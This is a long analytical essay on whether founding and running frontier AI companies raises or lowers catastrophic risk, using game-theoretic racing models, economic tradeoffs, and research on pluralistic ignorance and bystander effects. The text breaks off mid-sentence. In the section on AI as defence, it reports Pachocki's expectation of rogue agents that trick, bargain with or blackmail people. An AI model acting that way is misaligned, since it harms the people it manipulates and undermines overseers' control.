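Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% if none of five AI companies existed. Each founder believes that starting a company will cut the risk by two percentage points, but each company actually adds one point by speeding up the race.

| Company | Risk before it joins | Risk its founder expects | Risk after it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| B | 11% | 9% | 12% |
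| C | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| D | 13% | 11% | 14% |
| E | 14% | 12% | 15% |

If all five founders were right, they would have eliminated the risk. Instead it has risen by half, from 10% to 15%. None of them will find out that his own company raised it, because each can see only the world in which his company exists. Each will say that the risk would be 17% without his company, when it would be 14%. The rising risk also encourages the later founders, since E sees a more dangerous world than A did and therefore more need for a careful company.

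People who aren't greedy can still wrongly conclude that founding an AI company would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a hundred honest people consider founding one. Each would add one percentage point to the risk, but their estimates of their own effect are normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of two points. If only those who expect to cut the risk by at least two points think founding a company is worth the trouble, about seven will go ahead, and all seven will be wrong. Philosophers call a version of this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the people who act tend to be those who most overestimate the good they'll do.

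Self-interest makes a founder's comparison of r1 and r0 even less reliable. A founder who concludes that r1 is below r0 may become a billionaire, while one who concludes the opposite has to find another job. Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk in 2017 that the prospect of money had been driving their decisions, but few people are that frank with themselves. The mortgage managers who bought second homes before the crash show that a belief can be sincere, profitable and wrong. A useful test is to ask each founder whether he would accept the same argument from a competitor. Most evidently wouldn't, because their case depends largely on competitors being careless.

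The real history somewhat resembles the table. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, Anthropic began as a safer alternative to OpenAI, and ChatGPT then set off a race. This is good evidence that the new companies sped up the field, but weaker evidence that they raised the total risk, because some of them also produced safety research that Google might not have done alone.

A founder who regrets entering the field may still be right to stay. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without any of the five companies, is 15% with all of them, and would rise to 17% if the most careful one quit now. The five companies together have raised the risk, but the careful one would raise it further by quitting. So Amodei could be right that Anthropic should continue today even if founding it was a mistake.

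### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competition can push developers to take risks that none of them likes. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and everybody gets 0 if there is one. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster therefore hits every team equally, including those that were careful.

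The remaining parameter, enmity (e), measures how much the teams hate losing to each other. A team that loses to a safe winner gets a payoff of 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the runner-up can overtake it by going just below 0.4. Winning that way is worth about 0.4 to the runner-up, and losing is worth only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so it takes the gamble. If the leader chooses 0.6, the runner-up would have to go below 0.3 to win, and losing is worth 0.3 as well, so it has no reason to bother. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

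s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the teams hated each other completely (e = 1), the chance would be 70%. If they minded losing only a little (e = 0.3 or less), the leader could be perfectly safe.

More teams raise the chance of disaster because they shrink the leader's advantage. If each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With complete enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. The danger is lower when differences in capability are large compared with the speed a team can gain by cutting corners, because the leader is then usually well ahead.

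In this model, a new company reduces the danger only if it pulls far ahead or if the others wouldn't much mind losing to it. The founders' emails about DeepMind suggest that OpenAI began with plenty of enmity. However, the model treats safety only as a disadvantage and leaves out the copying of good practices, which Amodei's case depends on. Its teams also differ only in strength, not in how careful they are, so it can't show whether a careful entrant would make the others behave better.

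### Would each stop if the others did?

A company that fears its own AI may prefer that both it and its rival stop, rather than build alone. It would then stop if it were sure its rival would too, and it builds only because it isn't sure. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the two companies can solve it by trusting each other. People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma instead. In that game, each side does best by building while the other stops. Each builds no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped, and a promise to stop works only if somebody enforces it.

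At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favor a pause if every competitor joined in. Their statements fit an assurance game, in which each player is willing to stop if the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, quotes them and models two profit-seeking firms whose research might permanently end both businesses. Roughly, each firm compares how much further research would add to its profits with the chance of disaster. If another month of research would raise all its future profits by 3% and carries a 1% chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance is 5%, the firm prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too.

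When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, although competition may push them further than a monopolist would go. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. They may also do so if each suspects that the other would never stop. If trust is low enough, racing to disaster is the only stable outcome, even if both firms would gladly have stopped.

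More information helps in this model, whereas in *Racing to the precipice* the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The two results concern different kinds of information. A trailing team that learns it is only slightly behind knows how much safety to sacrifice to win, while one that learns the leader has stopped can stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh changed the model in September, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In the new version, firms can slow down and speed up again, safety research advances at its own steady rate, and the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research. Among the patterns they mainly study, only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are stable in a middle range, and only pacing is stable when the danger is high. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its AI models can build a large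 lead before its rival reacts.

These firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier still if the firms also cared about the harm to everybody else. In this model, a high enough danger makes two selfish firms slow down, which is awkward for a leader who says that the danger is very high and that competition leaves him no choice. He could correctly reply that the real race has more than two firms, that they can't see inside each other's laboratories, or that some of them think the danger is low. If he means it, we'd expect him to be working to reduce the secrecy and the disagreement.

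Other theorists are gloomier. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is. Some simple algebra shows how the size of a shared disaster can drop out of the decision. Say that AI causes a disaster of cost D with probability q, whoever builds it. If it goes well, the first to build gets W and the other gets L. If my rival is certain to build, my choices are worth

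building first: (1 − q)W − qD

letting the rival build first: (1 − q)L − qD

The difference is (1 − q)(W − L), which doesn't depend on D. I face the same risk of disaster either way, so I may as well try to win. This is the "anyway" argument in its simplest form, and it assumes the rival is certain to build. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back because I do, waiting avoids a tenth of the expected disaster, and a large enough D will outweigh the prize.

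*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. People who want their own side to race assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which the opponent will race regardless. The two sides disagree about how much rivals respond to one another. American labs probably respond a good deal, since they hire each other's staff and follow each other's releases closely. It is much harder to say whether China's government would respond.

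### What could the benefits justify?

The reasons for building AI discussed so far involve reducing risk, but someone might accept extra risk for the sake of AI's benefits. Amodei has personal reasons to want those benefits soon. His father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure, and he survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

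The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied this trade in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, society decides how long to run an AI that raises income by a fraction g each year and has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them while staying alive matters as much as ever. Society should keep the AI running as long as

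g / δ > v

Take growth of 10% a year, an extinction risk of 1% a year, and a year of life that is worth six years of consumption today. Then g/δ is 10, and society should stop once people are rich enough for v to have climbed from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value:

| When income doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to | Years of AI before stopping | Income by then | Total extinction risk accepted |
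|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| A quarter | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| An eighth | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

Economists use all three assumptions, and the acceptable risk differs between them by a factor of fourteen. A leader who says the economic benefits are worth the risk is therefore relying on a view about the value of money that he has probably never stated. Under the more cautious assumptions, some risks are too high for any amount of money to justify. In a single gamble that would make everybody either infinitely rich or dead, people should accept at most a 14% chance of death if the value of an extra dollar falls to a quarter with each doubling, and at most 8% if it falls to an eighth. Amodei's 25% would exceed both limits if it were a probability of extinction.

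Longer lives can justify far more risk than higher income can, because years of life are also what extinction takes away. If AI would raise a person's remaining years from forty to eighty, that person breaks even in expected years of life at a 50% risk of dying now. Amodei is therefore wise to emphasize medicine. But this calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet, and anyone who gives future generations much weight will accept far less risk.

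The argument from medical benefits compares building AI now with never building it, but the alternative is usually to build it a little later. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would be expected to save more living people than would die during that year. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, the medical benefits are a reason to take that extra time.

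Later work has moved somewhat in this direction. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a blog post that builds on Jones's paper, calculated how long society should pause before using such an AI. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code, and the corrected version finds that some pause is best in certain cases. Jones has since studied how much society should spend on making AI safer, in a 2025 paper he lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). On the figures used above, removing a 1% risk of losing forty years of life would be worth 2.4 years of consumption to each person (0.01 × 40 × 6).

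Jones's model concerns a decision by humanity as a whole, so its answer doesn't automatically apply to a single company. If others would build AI anyway, they would also find the cures, perhaps a few months later. A founder who disclaims the extinction risk because somebody else would have caused it can't also take full credit for curing cancer. Amodei seems to recognize this, since he wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

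### Other people's lives

The planner in Jones's model counts everyone's gains and losses, but people who can't opt out of the risk a company takes may get little of the gains. In the model, the rich should also be the most cautious, because more money does so little for them, while a subsistence farmer might reasonably accept a higher risk for a much higher income. But billionaires are making the decision, and they can't guarantee that the farmer will get that income.

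How serious this is depends on which defence a leader uses. If his company really does lower the risk, the farmer is safer and would presumably agree to what he is doing. If he accepts that his company raises the risk but thinks the benefits are worth it, he is risking her life for those benefits without her permission. But he decides for himself which of the two he is doing, based on a risk estimate that nobody can check.

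Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction is inconsistent with how societies treat other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, must take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is a good argument against a government that lets companies run this risk, but a weaker one against a company that believes the risk would be higher without it, because a nuclear operator can be sure that shutting down a reactor ends the danger from it.

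### AI as protection against AI

Pachocki gives a different reason to build AI, which is defense. He wrote that AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that there is little time to use the best models to secure critical systems. He also expects agents that pursue their own goals and trick, bargain with or blackmail people, as well as new technologies such as engineered pathogens. OpenAI therefore wants powerful, aligned AI that can secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

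He set limits on this argument, writing that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes. He also said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling where necessary, even if it had to act alone.

Pachocki's argument is stronger for using powerful models than for training more powerful ones. Defenders can repair critical systems with the models they already have, and their lead over attackers protects them. If the strongest lab trains a still stronger model, it extends that lead for a while, but it also shows rivals what is possible and creates another model that thieves could steal. The case for more training is good when a dangerous competitor is close behind, but weak when the nearest competitors are other labs that have said they would like to slow down. The argument also assumes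 that the defending AI is aligned, and Pachocki says no lab has solved alignment well enough.

### What the defence commits its holders to

Outsiders can't measure r0 or r1, but they can check whether a leader behaves like someone who believes that r1 is lower. Each version of the defence implies something about conduct:

1. Someone who builds only because others would build anyway should support binding limits on everybody, including his own company. Such limits would remove his reason for racing.
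2. Someone who wants a careful company in front should slow down when his company is in front, because the lead is useful mainly for the time it buys.
3. Someone who claims to be more careful than his rivals should let outsiders verify it and give away his safety methods, since a rival's AI can cause a catastrophe too.
4. Someone who builds AI for defence should get it to defenders before anyone else.
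5. All of them should say what evidence would convince them that their company was making things worse.

A leader could do all this and still be wrong, as the five founders could, but a leader who does none of it probably has some other reason to build AI.

The lobbying record on binding limits is mixed, but the latest requests are stronger. Pachocki's call for mandatory standards passes this part of the test. In November Amodei asked Congress for a law with a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He also said that states should mostly be free to go further and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted to escape stricter rules would be unlikely to add the last two points. He could still fail this part if Anthropic's lobbyists ask for less than he did in his essay.

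On November 30 Amodei revealed that Anthropic's pretraining delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this "very substantial" in so close a race, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Moving these people sacrifices work on stronger models and is hard to fake for long.

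The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The difference isn't hypocritical in itself, because a person who thinks everyone should wait 60 days can consistently wait 14 while his rivals don't wait at all, just as someone can favor higher taxes without volunteering to pay them. If Anthropic were two months ahead, a 60-day wait would use up its whole lead, and a 14-day wait about a quarter of it. But under the defence, the purpose of a lead is to allow time for safety, so Anthropic ought to wait longer whenever it is further ahead. Amodei has said only that the period may grow.

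The delays are also small compared with the speed of progress. METR, an outside evaluator, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At double speed, a lab that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. METR's report does count in Anthropic's favor on verification, since Anthropic gave METR access and METR then published an uncomfortable finding about the company.

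Both labs are weakest at saying what would change their minds. Pachocki doesn't say what would require OpenAI to hold back. Amodei promises to stop if safe AI seemed impossible, but his own defence requires Anthropic to stop much sooner. Even if AI can be built safely, Anthropic might be raising the risk by making everyone hurry. He has never said what evidence would persuade him of that, and if a rival sped up because of Anthropic, he would see it as another reason to stay in the race.

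## Do leaders misread how worried their peers are?

A leader who would stop building AI if his rivals stopped has to guess what they would do. If he and his rivals each wrongly think the others are unworried, they all keep building. Social psychologists have studied this kind of mistake for a century, in fraternities, prisons and boardrooms. They call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but act against it because they wrongly think most others don't share it. If this has happened among AI leaders, their conduct could fall short of their beliefs even though none of them is lying or reckless.

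### From fraternities to boardrooms

The psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924, and he and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term pluralistic ignorance in 1931. Katz had surveyed students at Syracuse University, where most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out. Miller (2023) explains in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* that the votes were puzzling because the tolerant members were the majority, not a minority afraid of disapproval. Their other answers showed that they thought they were outnumbered.

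People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A group can make this error and still underestimate how many of its members are worried, even though the two errors sound like opposites. Suppose 70% of a group is worried, but the worried members guess 40% and the calm members guess 20%. Each side thinks its own view is more common than the other side thinks it is, yet the average guess is 34%, less than half the true figure.

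The cause of the error depends on how well people can see each other. In a large group, they judge by the most visible members, who are often the most extreme. Miller cites studies in which prison guards thought their colleagues were less sympathetic to inmates than they themselves were, largely because the hardliners had made themselves spokesmen. Students at Vassar College overestimated how liberal their classmates were because the most liberal ones were the loudest. In a lecture hall, being able to see everyone misleads people. Confused students keep their hands down for fear of asking something stupid, and each takes the other lowered hands as a sign that the rest have understood.

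AI researchers are a large group, like the one at Vassar, and may judge their field by the people who post most. There are few lab heads, and they watch one another closely, but they mostly see product launches.

In the best-known modern study of how people misjudge their peers, published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student felt. On an 11-point scale, students put themselves at about 5 and the average student at about 7. They thought even their own friends were more comfortable than they were. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes an earlier survey with a similar result. Almost two-thirds of the students said that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities,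 and fewer than 20% chose a more permissive statement. But over 60% picked one of the more permissive statements to describe the general attitude on campus.

Some of these students may have understated their own enthusiasm for drinking to look sensible to a researcher, which would make the misperception look larger than it was. But that probably doesn't explain all of it, since new students who learned about the misperception later reported drinking less than students who had discussed responsible decisions instead. Prentice and Miller also found that men's own attitudes moved over time toward the position they wrongly attributed to the average student. Similarly, a worried executive who spends years among people he thinks are calm may become calm himself, and a survey would then find no hidden worry.

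In *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, Westphal and Bednar (2005) studied people much more like AI leaders. They surveyed outside directors (board members who don't work for the company) at more than 200 medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, its outside directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their doubts about its strategy. This made them less likely to voice those doubts in meetings and made the board less likely to change course. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that "each individual doesn't want to be the first to speak up."

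The magazine's example is a Denver charity that wanted to give clean needles to drug users in the 1990s. When the city council refused to make this legal, one outspoken board member urged the charity to do it anyway. Mary Seawell and the seven remaining members were uncomfortable with breaking the law, but they sat through months of meetings about how to do it because each saw that nobody else was objecting. When Seawell finally objected, several others quickly agreed.

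Westphal and Bednar found the error most often on boards whose members had few friendships with one another and different backgrounds. This was surprising because people usually blame silent boards on too much closeness. If the pattern holds in AI, Anthropic's founders, who have worked together since their OpenAI days, should judge one another's worries fairly well. Leaders of rival labs should do worse, particularly those who have faced each other in court. The comparison is limited because a director can change a board's decision by speaking up, whereas Amodei has no vote on what OpenAI trains next.

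People can also misjudge the views of their whole country. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) cites a 125-nation study by the economist Peter Andre and his colleagues, in which 69% of people said they would give 1% of their monthly household income to fight climate change. Respondents' average guess was that 43% of their compatriots would say yes. People who have no idea tend to guess near 50%, which makes any popular view look underestimated, but that can't be the whole explanation here because the average guess was below 50%.

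But respondents could say yes without paying anything. If Andre's team had collected the 1%, the share who paid might have been closer to 43% than to 69%. People can be wrong about what others say but roughly right about what those others would do, and the same could be true of AI leaders.

### When people know the cost of speaking

A person may also stay quiet while judging their peers' views correctly. An engineer might know that half the people she works with agree with her and still say nothing, because she would lose her job. The economist Timur Kuran called it preference falsification when people state a view they do not hold because they would be punished for their real one. Keeping silent for the same reason is a milder version.

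Gavrilets and colleagues put both kinds of silence into one model. In a simplified version that gives each influence equal weight,

value of speaking = own conviction + perceived conviction of others − cost of speaking

Conviction runs from −1 (strongly for racing) to 1 (strongly for slowing down). To predict whether a person speaks up for slowing down, we add their conviction to what they think their colleagues' average is, then subtract the penalty for speaking. They speak if the total is above zero. Suppose the engineer's conviction is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.3. If she thinks her colleagues average −0.4, the total is −0.2 and she keeps quiet. If she learns that they average 0.5, the total rises to 0.7 and she speaks. But if the penalty is 1.2, the total is −0.2 even when she is right about her colleagues, and she keeps quiet. Publishing a staff survey wouldn't change that, and somebody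 would have to make it safer to speak.

The full model also lets people change their minds, and it produces pluralistic ignorance even when nobody hides anything, because attitudes can change faster than other people notice. This seems quite likely in AI. In the summer of 2026, a rival who still relied on Amodei's 2024 remark against slowing down would have misread him only because the information was two years old.

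#### Exit agreements, shares and loyalty

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the promise. Never having used that power is a weak defense, since a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that nearly everyone obeys.

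The rule against mentioning the agreement matters most for pluralistic ignorance. When a colleague left without comment, those who stayed couldn't tell whether she was content or had signed away her right to complain. If they assumed she was content when she had kept quiet for financial reasons, they were wrong about what she believed.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included promises not to criticize the company in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said Anthropic would not enforce those promises against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

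In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they worried about came from activities no law yet covered.

Shares discourage criticism even without a special clause, but the risk of lowering their price may matter less than people assume. An employee with $2 million in shares who thinks her criticism would knock 1% off the company's value stands to lose $20,000. Losing her job and the shares she would have received over the next few years could easily cost her fifty times as much. Coxon took this larger kind of loss when he left Anthropic.

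In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Some surely signed out of loyalty to him, but others may have wanted to protect a planned sale of employee shares, or may have signed because nearly everyone around them had. Ilya Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal a few days earlier. These possible motives make the letter weaker evidence of how the staff felt about Altman, or about the board's worries, than it might appear.

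Chief executives have to consider investors, customers and a government, though they don't have to fear their own exit agreements. The weekend several chief executives endorsed a slowdown, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

### Ten executives

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how little a group's behavior can reveal about its members. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten executives are deciding whether to call publicly for a slowdown, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The executive with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with threshold 1. Once those two have spoken, the one with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all ten have spoken.

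If the second executive's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6. A journalist would describe the first industry as deeply alarmed and the second as complacent apart from one eccentric, even though nine of the ten executives are the same in both.

An outsider can make up for the missing voice. If a researcher with little to lose speaks out in the stalled group, the executives hear two voices. The two executives with threshold 2 then speak, making four voices, and the rest follow until all ten have spoken.

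This looks a lot like September 2026, when Coxon resigned and, four days later, four leaders endorsed a slowdown one after another, within nine hours by Berkowitz's timeline. But Altman had told his staff the day before that OpenAI was open to slowing down, so he hadn't been waiting for Amodei to change his mind, though he may have been waiting for others to join him before saying it publicly. All four were also reacting to the attack on Hugging Face and to an approaching election, so they may have been following each other or responding separately to the same events.

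In Granovetter's model, no one has to be wrong about what others think. An executive with a threshold of 2 might think no one agrees with her, or she might know that everyone does but not want to face the White House with only one ally. An industry can therefore stay silent without any pluralistic ignorance.

### Three tests for AI

Pluralistic ignorance can explain the labs' conduct only if concern is widespread, if peers underestimate it, and if the error changes what they do.

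Whether concern is widespread depends on how worried someone must be to count as concerned. Half of the researchers in the largest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. In contrast, Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the London team's survey "suggests not". Someone can give a 5% chance and still not be especially worried. The evidence of concern is stronger among industry leaders. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said they are concerned, though Zuckerberg and Huang have given no sign that they privately agree.

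The second test requires knowing what people in AI think their colleagues believe. No well-known survey of AI executives or frontier lab staff has included this question. The closest is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a pre-ChatGPT survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then what share of their peers would agree. They analyzed answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible.

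| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Ethical considerations can conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
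| Releasing a system that people can easily misuse is unethical | 59% | 57% |

Researchers greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed in scale, the approach that the big companies were then betting on. That fits the idea that people take the loudest view for the common one. However, every guess in the table lies closer to 50% than the truth does. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some of the error may be nothing more than the caution of people who don't know. (Confidence was no help. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses missed by 21 percentage points on average, the most of any group.)

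The results on AI's dangers give the theory little support. Respondents were divided over whether the field should make human-level AI a priority, with 58% in favor, and on average they correctly sensed that division. Their average guess was also about right for the share who wanted governments to regulate the field, which was 41%, although 31% of respondents guessed that it was less than a fifth. When asked whether AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, 36% thought it plausible. Michael and colleagues mention misjudgments when discussing many other results, but not this one.

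Respondents also made one error in the opposite direction. About 87% thought their field would be good for the world in future, but they underestimated that share by more than 15 points. Michael and colleagues suspect that pessimists get more than their share of public attention. If the same is true in the labs today, employees could be overestimating how worried their colleagues are.

Because 73% of the respondents were academics and all of them answered before the present race began, their answers are weak evidence about Altman or Hassabis. The only hint about the labs is that Marks said worry rises with seniority, while the employees called executives out of touch. If Marks and the employees were describing the same company, this would be a clear example of people underestimating their bosses' worry, but no outsider knows whether they were.

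As for the third test, a mistake about rivals could certainly change conduct in an assurance game. Give a leader 4 points if both he and his rival slow down, 3 if he races while the rival slows, 2 if both race and 0 if he slows alone. With p as the chance he gives to the rival slowing down, he should slow down if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be above two-thirds. Two leaders who would each be delighted to slow down together, but who each put the other's willingness at 50%, will both race. If they knew the truth, both would slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same knowledge would make no difference.

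### Can people who warn in public misread one another?

The obvious objection is that AI leaders, unlike the Princeton students who were uneasy about drinking, have made their fears public. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and each could see the others' names on the list. Their concern has been common knowledge ever since, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. On this account, pluralistic ignorance about the danger itself ended by May 2023, and the race got faster afterwards.

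I think this objection mostly succeeds, but leaders may read each other's warnings and not believe them. Gavrilets and colleagues note that observers sometimes trust honest signals too little and assume they hide the opposite motive. People in the industry do this openly. Huang, for example, has said that those who warn must have ulterior reasons. A leader who thinks the same of a rival will learn nothing about how worried the rival is from their signature on a warning.

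Leaders have better grounds for doubting one another's willingness to slow down. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the strongest models, and he founded xAI the same month. (Berkowitz writes that Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which overlooks the letter.) That gave other leaders reason to discount his later talk of slowing down. Leaders also can't easily ask each other about their intentions, because private talks between competitors about how fast to develop their products could break antitrust law. Huamani and Chan report that Altman has said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before it works on safety, but agreeing on a pace, unlike working on safety, requires knowing a rival's plans.

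That staff meeting offers one small piece of evidence about what a leader expected. Altman warned there that some other labs might not agree to slow down, and a day later the heads of three other labs had endorsed a slowdown. He may have underestimated them, but he had said only "some", and Zuckerberg soon proved him right.

Amodei and Hassabis don't fit the theory well. After their remarks at Davos, each knew that the other would accept a universal pause. Neither company paused in the eight months between Davos and the September endorsements. They may have doubted each other, but they also had other reasons to wait. They needed OpenAI, xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs to join, and Huamani and Chan list the profit motive and Trump's resistance among the remaining obstacles.

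The weeks after September 12 offer a rough test, since by then four leaders had said publicly that they wanted a slower pace. If misjudging each other had been the main obstacle, they should have slowed down a good deal. Anthropic did delay a training run and move staff to safety work, but it also added roughly $100 billion to its computing commitments. Berkowitz reports that on the night of the endorsements, David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks was wrong to treat insincerity as the only possible explanation, since a leader can sincerely want to slow down and still doubt that the other three do.

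## How does responsibility spread until nobody stops?

People can judge each other's worries correctly and still all do nothing, because each expects somebody else to act or thinks somebody else should. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. They began to study it after a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and the New York Times reported, in an account later researchers have questioned, that 38 neighbors had watched without calling the police. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) used students at New York University to test whether the number of witnesses might itself explain such inaction, which commentators had blamed on apathy and city life.

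Each student sat alone in a room and discussed personal problems over an intercom with people they believed were other students, but the voices were recordings. One was a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. Later he began to choke, stammered that he was going to die and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't ask what the others were doing about it.

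| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Went for help before the voice cut out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups were small, and 31% is only four people. But every student who thought she was the only listener eventually went for help, while more than a third of those who thought four others were listening never did. The students couldn't see anyone else, so they couldn't have misread others' calm faces, as people do in pluralistic ignorance.

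Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were visibly distressed, with trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students also reported that the other listeners hadn't affected what they did, which is hard to reconcile with the table. An AI researcher who is frightened, does nothing and sincerely denies that her colleagues have anything to do with it would resemble these students.

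Later research has made the effect look smaller. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from over 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies and among people who weren't strangers. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

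Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognize dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly than less dangerous ones. If that is right, the size of the danger matters less than how obvious it is. AI could be the most dangerous thing anybody has built, yet there may never be a moment when everyone in the office knows an emergency has begun. People who intervene also risk their careers rather than physical injury, and the bystander effect was stronger when the risks of intervening weren't physical. On the other hand, people who work together every day aren't strangers, which may weaken the effect.

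Evidence from real streets is more encouraging than evidence from laboratories. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim, and this was more likely when more people were present. Most individuals still did nothing. On average, 16 people were present and fewer than four stepped in.

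Whether that is any comfort about AI depends on how many people have to act. Suppose each of five listeners has an independent 31% chance of going for help. The chance that at least one goes is

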